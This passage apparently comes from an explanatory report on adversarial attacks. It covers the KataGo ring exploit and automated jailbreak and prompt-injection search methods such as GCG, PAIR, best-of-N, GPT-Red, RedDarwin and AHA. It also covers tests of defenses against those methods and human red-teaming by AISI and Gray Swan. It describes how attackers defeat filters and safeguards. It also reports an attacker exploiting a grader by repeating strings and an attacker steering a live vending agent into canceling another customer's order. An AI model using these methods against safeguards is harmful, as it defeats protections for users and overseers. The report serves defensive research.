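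This adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. The adversary can win because KataGo is strong only on average. KataGo learned to judge positions from games against itself, and those games apparently contained too few of these rings for it to learn how to judge them. An amateur sees that the ring is in danger and saves it.

People could also use the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the ring attack against several other strong Go programs. The adversary did less well against programs it hadn't trained on, winning only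 6.1 percent of games against one and 3.5 percent against another. The human evidently understood the weakness more generally than the adversary did.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training restored many of its wins. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and built two defended programs of their own:

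| Program | Defense | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
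| New program | A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program in the table still lost often to an opponent that had trained against it. The win rates don't rank the programs fairly, because each comes from a different adversary and the adversaries had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

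Tseng and colleagues used the program in the last row to test a theory about the cause of this weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that networks like KataGo's judge groups of stones by a local method that fails on large groups. The team trained a strong player with a transformer, a type of network without the same built-in focus on local patterns, but it was also vulnerable to the rings. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

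The defenses did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of retraining, a new adversary with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to block them. A developer who could find attacks much faster might eventually find and block them all, though nobody had managed this with KataGo by May 2024, the date of the newest version that Tseng and colleagues tested.

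These results are discouraging because Go should favor the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, and a beginner can learn to avoid the ring trap. A Go program also wouldn't have to play worse in ordinary games to become robust, whereas image classifiers seem to have to lose accuracy on ordinary images.

### Opponents who don't need to be subtle

Most of the experiments on images allow only small changes, such as 8 brightness levels per pixel, a limit few real attackers would accept. Someone who wants to hide a truck from a drone can throw a tarpaulin over it, and often can't control individual pixels anyway. If real opponents rarely make such small changes, why study them?

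The rule lets researchers count errors without asking people to judge every picture, because a change of a few levels almost never alters the right answer. Breaking a defense under this rule is also fair evidence that the defense is weak, because the rule restricts the attacker. An opponent with the same access and fewer restrictions can still choose a small change, so a classifier that fails under small changes will fail against that opponent too.

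The objection weakens claims of success more. A classifier that scores 75 percent against changes of 8 levels may do no better than an ordinary one against the tarpaulin. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against small changes measured one way gives only limited protection even against small changes measured another way.

The attacks on PDF detectors and KataGo largely avoid this problem because their rules came from the task. A malicious PDF has to remain a working file, and KataGo's adversary can only place stones or pass. A real opponent would face constraints more like these than like a limit on brightness levels.

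Laboratory attacks still leave out much of a real opponent's situation, including the difficulty of getting access to the target system. KataGo's developer publishes its networks, including versions from throughout its training, and the adversary trained against them. The owner of a military system would not publish such material. Secrecy doesn't protect a system completely, since Carlini and Wagner also trained substitutes for detectors they couldn't inspect and used them to get past the real ones. But they knew how the designers had trained the real detectors and had similar data.

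Cost is another omission. Training the ring adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about 53,000 hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $107,000, not counting the researchers' time or earlier experiments. A government could easily afford this, but it is far too much for someone who wants to win a game online. The person who learned the trick from the game records avoided that cost.

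Laboratory attacks are also weak evidence about motive, because researchers have a reason to break a defense: they can publish the result. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Perhaps the ring was too strange to find by accident, or perhaps nobody had enough reason to look for it. The experiments show how much computing was enough to find the weakness, but not how likely somebody was to try.

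### Altered objects and military sensors

An attacker who alters a real object cannot control the exact image the classifier receives. Distance, angle and lighting vary, and a camera may not register a difference of a few brightness levels. Researchers therefore make large changes to a small area, such as by adding a printed patch or putting stickers on a road sign. They compute the change by averaging over many simulated views, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random alterations. Stickers on a stop sign have made a classifier label it as a speed limit sign.

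A moving vehicle is harder to fool because it photographs the sign many times as it approaches and may have other sensors. A sticker that fools a color camera might not affect lidar, which measures distances with a laser. But the attacker might also jam the lidar.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defenses against such attacks through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. GARD's successor, SABER, is meant to find out whether the attacks work on military systems in the field. DARPA acknowledges that researchers have confirmed the risk from patches, but says they usually ran their tests under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. It describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown.

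DARPA's SABER program will create a red team that combines altered objects and attacks on AI models with hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA (2025) told possible contractors that it proposed to test whether such a team can assess military AI better than a team without these techniques. The program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's account of the program that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine the techniques "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

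The plan addresses some of what laboratory tests leave out. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so DARPA can see how much access matters. The team will also have to consider several sensors at once, since the ground vehicle has color cameras and lidar, and the drone has color and thermal cameras.

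AFCEA, a defense electronics association, reported that the program would start with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests of ground and air systems. Kitware didn't report any results.

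## Automated searches for jailbreaks of language models

An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by one level and measure whether the classifier's loss went up. Text can't be changed this gradually because a language model processes it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The attacker can only swap one token for another, and a small change in wording can change the reply a great deal.

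If the list has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are 128-bit keys. But an attacker doesn't have to find a single correct string, as they would with a key, because many different strings may jailbreak a model, and the attacker can tell from its replies which attempts came close.

An attacker who has the model's weights can still compute a gradient. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which way to move those numbers. The result usually falls between tokens, so the attacker has to round to a real token, for which the gradient's prediction may no longer hold. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. With image classifiers, by contrast, a gradient program that needed little computation could break defenses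 far more effectively than any person.

### The search loop

According to Nasr and colleagues, most automated attacks repeat four steps: they propose prompts, score the results, select the most promising attempts and update how they generate new prompts. The attacks differ mainly in where the prompts come from and what the score measures.

Zou and colleagues introduced a gradient-guided search in 2023. The attacker adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a forbidden request and keeps adjusting it to make a chosen reply more likely. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, write the objective as

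max over s of log p(y | x, s)

where x is the request, s is the suffix and y is the reply the attacker wants. At each step the program uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, tries them on the model and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues give the cost as 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations to find about 20 tokens. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token in such a suffix, so the gradient has to narrow a million candidates down to 512.

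The chosen reply is typically an agreeable opening, and a model may open agreeably and then write nothing useful. An attacker can aim at harm directly by giving each possible reply a harmfulness score ψ(y) and maximizing the average:

max over s of Σ p(y | x, s) · ψ(y), summed over all replies y

This has the same form as the average-case risk that reliability engineers calculate, except that the attacker wants to raise it. Early in the search, nearly every reply is a refusal that scores zero, so the attacker has as little guidance as the searcher in the 30-bit example who learned only whether each guess had failed.

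Xu and colleagues proved that the two objectives are closely related. Raising the logarithm of the average harm means making harmful replies more likely, with each reply weighted by its current probability times its score. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of the time, gives a vague answer with a score of 0.2 in 1.9 percent of cases, and gives a complete answer with a score of 1 in 0.1 percent. The weights are 0.0038 and 0.001, so at this point the search should give the vague answer 79 percent of the total weight. Harmful replies are too rare to sample in these proportions, so they build substitutes from the model's own replies. Their search succeeded on 75 percent of harmful agent tasks against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, compared with 62 percent for the best earlier method they tried.

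A language model can also write the proposals after reading earlier attempts and the replies to them. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks, describe two well-known examples. PAIR refines its prompt repeatedly, while TAP explores a tree of variants and prunes it. The objective is

max over q of J(q, reply to q)

where q is the prompt and J is a score that usually comes from another language model.

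In Nasr and colleagues' version, a model proposed eight prompts at a time, and a critic model scored each from 1 to 10. They explain that a simple pass or fail would have turned the method into a random search. The attacking model also received the target's responses. The program kept its best prompts in separate groups by length and diversity, so that it had several different ideas to build on. Across the defenses and models they tested, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, far fewer than 256,000, although each proposal also required running a large attacking model.

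The simplest method needs no score beyond success or failure. The attacker varies the prompt at random, or asks a model for a fresh version each time, and stops when one works. Researchers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of tries, and its objective is at least one success. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 1 percent, 100 tries succeed 63 percent of the time and 500 tries succeed 99.3 percent of the time.

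Some forbidden requests are harder to break than others, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose that p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of requests. The average share still unbroken after N tries is then 1/(N + 1), which is 10 percent after 9 tries and 1 percent after 99. This is approximately a power law, in which ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. If the set contains more very hard requests, the unbroken share might fall only in proportion to 1/√N, and the attacker would need 100 times as many tries for the same tenfold reduction. The curve flattens because the easy requests break first. A developer who stops testing when it flattens could conclude that the remaining requests are safe, although under a power law more of them would break with further tries.

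Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. It writes prompts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that earned high rewards:

max over φ of the average reward R(q), for prompts q that an attacker with weights φ writes

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, showed it the reply and a score after each try, and ran 32 sessions for each task. Training let the attacker carry what it learned in one session into the next.

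By December 2025, OpenAI was using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one, trained with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent products. GPT-Red plants text in a web page, file or email that another model will read. It earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules about what an outsider could change. The defending models train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't do well by refusing every task.

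With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's particular faults. KataGo trained against copies of itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is why it never learned to handle the ring attack.

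OpenAI also measured how much feedback helps an attacking model. It gave the model the same number of queries in two settings. In one, the model made independent attempts, and in the other, it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The model succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage generally grew with the number of queries.

### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to beat it. The papers that introduced these defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

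| Defense | Method | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Search by a language model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search by a language model | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program optimized | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
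| StruQ | Trains the model on planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on planted instructions | Search by a language model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | Search by a language model | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | Search by a language model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
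| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search by a language model | 95% |

The attacks varied in how much they were adapted to each defense. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had each let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the attacks that beat them looked like those that beat undefended models, so the search only had to write new text. Against the models trained on earlier attacks, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning usually imitated instructions from the system's operator. It also received the method section of the paper describing each defense.

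Progress during training was clearest in the attack on Data Sentinel. The attacker's first prompts all failed. Midway through, a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defense.

MELON, a defense for AI agents, repeats the agent's run with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about this design, because it happened to find text that affected the agent only in the real run. When the researchers described the design to the attacking model, the success rate rose to 95 percent.

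The results also depend on the model behind the defense. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75 percent of the time without a defense and 47 percent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this. AgentDojo's fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a useless defense tested on that model with those attacks would get a perfect score.

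PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters but interfered with ordinary work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without a defense and 39 percent with PIGuard. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking legitimate work, since an agent that does less gives an attacker less to exploit.

The 12 defenses do not include having an agent plan all its actions before it reads any outside text, so that planted instructions cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left this approach out because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. They note that it suits only a limited range of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

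### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000. The contestants beat every challenge by writing text to plant in an agent's data, watching the agent's reasoning and actions, and trying again.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 percent with up to 800 queries per scenario. But hundreds of people worked on a typical scenario, and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. A large group of people found attacks that the search missed, but one person's lead of six percentage points is weak evidence that individual experts were better than the search.

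A challenge that someone has beaten may still be hard to beat reliably. Against one Gemini model, 11.1 percent of submissions worked without MELON, compared with 0.4 percent with it. At the lower rate, a large group of attackers will still get through, but a person who tries a few times probably won't. However, the contest is a poor measure of this effect. Several defended challenges had higher success rates than the undefended ones, perhaps because different people put in different amounts of effort.

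OpenAI recreated an earlier contest on planted instructions and ran its program GPT-Red against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people, according to OpenAI's research announcement *GPT-Red* (2026). Part of this gain came from better general models. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people with a single attack and did much better when it could test its attacks first.

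OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and GPT-Red had trained against other OpenAI models. The human figure is also an average success rate, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if anyone succeeded, so a large enough group might still do better than 13 percent. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. Still, the old claim that experts routinely outdo automated methods no longer holds for prompt injection in prepared scenarios.

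GPT-Red has also worked outside a benchmark. OpenAI set it against an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and gave it three goals, including lowering a price and canceling another customer's order. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then achieved all three against the live agent.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the recreated contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4 percent. One class of attack that GPT-Red's predecessor discovered worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. The attacks that people wrote for the original contest all failed against GPT-5.6, but this was a static test, since the attacks were not adapted to the new model.

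The 4 percent figure is better evidence because GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to the model's replies. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Patched versions of KataGo also held up well against the adversary they had trained on, but then lost to new adversaries trained against them. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a fairer test.

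### Attackers that do their own research

According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers often repeated known tricks or produced new ones that didn't work. Several systems from 2026 try to overcome this by having an AI agent change the attack method as well as the prompt.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) began with 47 published jailbreak methods and turned each into a program. A coding agent then revised the programs, combined pairs of them or wrote new ones, and tested the resulting programs on four models, using 50 forbidden requests. The agent read the full record of each attempt, including the failures, and kept a program only if it beat the ones it came from.

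The system chose which programs to combine based partly on how well their earlier combinations had performed. If three combinations involving a program had average success rates of 90, 80 and 70 percent, its estimated value as a parent would be (1 + 2.4) / (2 + 3), or 68 percent. An untried program started at 50 percent. The system chose at random around these estimates, so it still sometimes tried parents whose value was uncertain. A mediocre attack could therefore remain in use because it contained a part that made other attacks stronger.

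Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8 to 47.3 percent on the requests and models used for development. Ma and colleagues then froze the programs and tested some of the best on new requests. On three models not used in development, the selected new programs averaged 64.6 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the selected originals. Individual programs were less dependable, and one fell from 96.5 percent in development to 12 percent on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

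In the last test, an agent could choose among the programs and adapt them, with at most ten queries to the target for each of 50 requests. It succeeded on all 50 against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 percent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 percent against Gemini 3.8 Flash. These were jailbreaks by a user, while OpenAI's figures were mostly for prompt injections, so the result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict them. But it shows that training against one kind of attack may not prevent another. Ma and colleagues note that a smaller GPT-5.6 model had been among their development targets, which may have helped.

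The library accounts for much of this success, though the attacking agent matters too. On 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, an agent using the Kimi K3 model succeeded on 25 percent without the library, 50 percent with the library's original methods and 75 percent with the full library. An agent using Grok 4.6 succeeded on 30 percent without the library and 50 percent with the full library.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes AHA, an attack system designed to learn why an attack works. One part of the system writes down a hypothesis about a weakness and the evidence that would refute it. A second part designs an attack to test the hypothesis, and a third reads the record of the attack and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or undecided. Every ten rounds, a critic looks for gaps and for attacks that were scored as successes without really succeeding.

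AHA keeps a hypothesis after at least three confirmations, including one successful attack, if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, which passes, but three in five give 4/7, which doesn't. The rule guards against a single lucky success. Removing the critic barely changed the success rate during the search, but lowered success on new tasks by about 18 percentage points. The critic seems to have removed explanations that fitted only the tasks where AHA found them.

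The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running three models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The results don't show how the agents perform with models from their own makers, Anthropic and OpenAI. AHA used at most 100 test attacks per setting to develop its hypotheses. It then had one try at each new task, with no feedback.

| Tasks | Agent | AHA | Best of five other automated methods | Attacks published with the tasks |
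|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Claude Code | 77% | 59% | 65% |
| AgentHazard | Codex | 75% | 64% | 55% |
| AgentDyn | Claude Code | 25% | 11% | 11% |
| AgentDyn | Codex | 20% | 7% | 5% |
| DTap | Claude Code | 48% | 42% | 49% |
| DTap | Codex | 37% | 35% | 37% |

AHA averaged 47.0 percent, and the strongest of the other methods averaged 32.8 percent. But the published attacks in the last column averaged about 37 percent, better than any of the five other methods, and on DTap they did slightly better than AHA without any search. Allowing a single try without feedback removes the main advantage of a search, so these rates reflect how well a lesson transfers more than what an attacker could achieve by persisting.

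Mao and colleagues also used the explanations for defense. Unlike a list of successful prompts, the explanations identified the conditions that had made the attacks possible. When they patched those conditions, attack success on AgentHazard fell by 41 percentage points. The best general-purpose defense they tried did about 14 points worse.

### Errors in counting successes

Most of these systems use a program or another language model to decide whether an attack worked, because an automated search may produce many thousands of replies and a human judge can read only a few hundred. If this automated grader makes mistakes, the search will tend to find them.

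Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly marks 1 percent of its replies as harmful. If the errors are independent, an attacker appears to succeed on 9.6 percent of requests with ten tries each, and on 99.97 percent with 800. The apparent success rate could be even higher if the search learns from the grader's scores, because it will move towards replies that fool the grader.

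When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, the attacker was supposed to make the model print a certain phrase. It found it could raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited the tendency of language models to echo text and revealed little about the defense. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. They also found errors in the contest's automatic checks and used human judges to settle appeals.

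Wallace and colleagues found another loophole in jailbreak training. An attacker can include forbidden material in its own prompt and ask the model to translate it. The reply looks harmful but gives the attacker nothing new, so GPT-Red's training rejects such attempts. For other jailbreaks, GPT-Red's reward depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so it receives a smaller reward when the model merely agrees to a request.

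The results for RedDarwin deserve some caution because one language model judged all the attacks, including those the system learned from. Ma and colleagues counted only the highest mark on a five-point scale as a success, and they report that the judge agreed strongly with people on a sample of replies. Independent errors alone are unlikely to explain the 100 percent result. Even if the judge wrongly marked 5 percent of replies as successes, ten tries against a perfectly safe model would produce an apparent success rate of only 40 percent. But the system might have learned to write attacks that draw replies this judge overrates.

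Graders can also miss successful jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's final answer may look safe after its planning, memory or use of tools has already gone wrong. For example, a filter might remove a dangerous reply after the agent has carried out a harmful action. A grader therefore needs to check an agent's actions as well as its final text.

### How well jailbroken models perform

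A jailbreak may get a model to answer and still make the answer worse. Many jailbreaks disguise a request in a cipher or surround it with an elaborate story, so the model has to deal with the disguise as well as the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a jailbreak reduces this to 60 percent, the tax is 25 percent. A high tax would protect the public even after a successful attack, because the attacker would receive worse instructions.

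*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy Anthropic's Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 percent. Opus could decode ciphers that weaker models could not. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus's accuracy by only about 2 percent, so an attacker can sometimes get past the safeguards and still get a good answer.

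The tax was higher for longer jailbreaks and for questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, it averaged 21.8 percent on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12 percent on the set that required the least. Zhu and colleagues used only five sets of questions, so they regard the link with reasoning as suggestive.

They also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and counted the best result for each jailbreak. This is a sensible precaution for a developer, who wants to avoid underestimating an attacker, but a real attacker who doesn't know the right answers would find it harder to tell which way of asking worked best.

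Multiple-choice questions are a limited test of whether a model could help someone carry out a long project. In a preliminary experiment on an agent task, several of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40 percent. Mistakes may accumulate over many steps, so this loss could still offer some protection on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe. The loss was also smaller for Opus than for Haiku, which suggests that stronger models will lose even less.

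## Human red teams and attacks on AI systems in use

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a crowd of people found attacks that an automated search had missed. AI developers and governments still rely on people to attack language models, both before and after release. These red teams work with permission and report what they find. Criminals and spies also attack the models illicitly, and their successes are much harder to count.

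### Who attacks and what counts as a break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has attacked models from most of the leading developers. Its red team gets far more help than a criminal would. To help the team test safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its protective systems, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and its internal policy on requests related to biological misuse. The team could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the team could probe the others separately.

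This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, but it also means a break by AISI doesn't prove that an outsider could do it as quickly.

The team does only part of its work by hand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team then sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the model eventually supplied a list of materials and a recipe.

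Anyone can compete for prizes in public red-teaming contests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs several large ones on a website where contestants attack models without knowing which is which. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which the models' made-up names differed for each contestant, so that people wouldn't all pick the model reputed to be weakest. Contestants could try an attack several times and submit it for judging once they had seen it work.

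The rules of a contest affect which attacks contestants find. Nasr and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task, a stricter rule than they used for automated attacks. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200. This gave contestants a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked, which a real attacker might not bother to do.

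An attacker may get one forbidden answer by luck. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, each a single method that works across many forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, distinguishes them from getting a model to write one toxic sentence. Somebody planning a biological attack would need accurate answers over many exchanges, so a universal jailbreak is much closer to the real threat.

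Red teams may also be short of time. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both what users write and what the model replies. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that a language model used to generate the filters' training examples.

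Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

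Anthropic first tested this version on a static set of 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the filters cut the attack success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In February 2025 Anthropic put this version online and invited the public to attack it. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels of the challenge within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

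The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack partly because it refused so many requests. A filter that customers will tolerate has to let more through, and some of that may be useful to an attacker.

Anthropic announced a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. A first check that uses little compute monitors signals from inside the model as it writes, and a more powerful filter examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. Anthropic reported that the system refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and that its red team had not found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. A month later, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

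### Hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI measures a model's resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model, because a publicly known attack worked. They needed more than seven hours for the second and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

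The averages combine very different times. On one model Davies described, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. The time for a single category also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours depending on the developer. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the time needed surely depends on the team's skill and the attacks it already has.

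AISI has found little evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. Across the models in one of Gray Swan's contests, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributes the improvement mostly to the effort some developers have put into safeguards.

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In 2026, according to The Decoder, the team took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

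According to a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

Defenses may still have improved even though the six hours for GPT-5.5 is slightly less than the seven hours from the earlier comparison. The earlier test concerned biology, which developers defend most heavily, while the later one concerned hacking. AISI's team had presumably also become more skilled.

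### Public contests

A contest can put far more people to work on a model than any institute employs. Gray Swan's contests have grown as follows:

| Contest | Attackers | Attempts | Breaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, March to April 2025 | Thousands | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 22 |
| Prompt-injection contest, results published in 2026 | More than 400 | More than 250,000 | At least one on every model | 13 |
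| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 26 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, in which contestants tried to get AI agents to misbehave in 44 specific ways, such as revealing secrets or taking forbidden actions with their tools. Some of the models had not yet been released. The share of conversations in which contestants succeeded ranged from 1.47 percent for the most resistant model, a version of Claude, to 6.49 percent for a version of Llama. The sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 contestants (Gray Swan, 2025).

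Despite these low rates, five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each. If a unique break means one kind of misbehavior on one model, 22 × 44 = 968 were possible, and each of the five found about 95 percent of them.

The second contest concerned prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, reports that attacks developed on resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. This gives attackers a reason to practice on the most resistant model they can find. It also means that a developer with weak defenses may be vulnerable to attacks designed for another company's product.

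Gray Swan has since repeated its prompt-injection contest regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, a three-week contest with large prizes now targets agents in the form customers use. Reflection calls it the most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though it co-sponsors the contest and so isn't neutral.

In the Hazard Hunt, Gray Swan counted every message from a contestant as an attempt, whereas in 2025 it had counted whole conversations. The overall rate of 2.8 percent is therefore not comparable with the earlier rates. Among the models Gray Swan ranked, the rate varied from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

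### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tried to measure in dollars how well AI systems resist attacks. In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, prepared 1,500 attacks from mostly public components. A program made 1,000 of them by combining components at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

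| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

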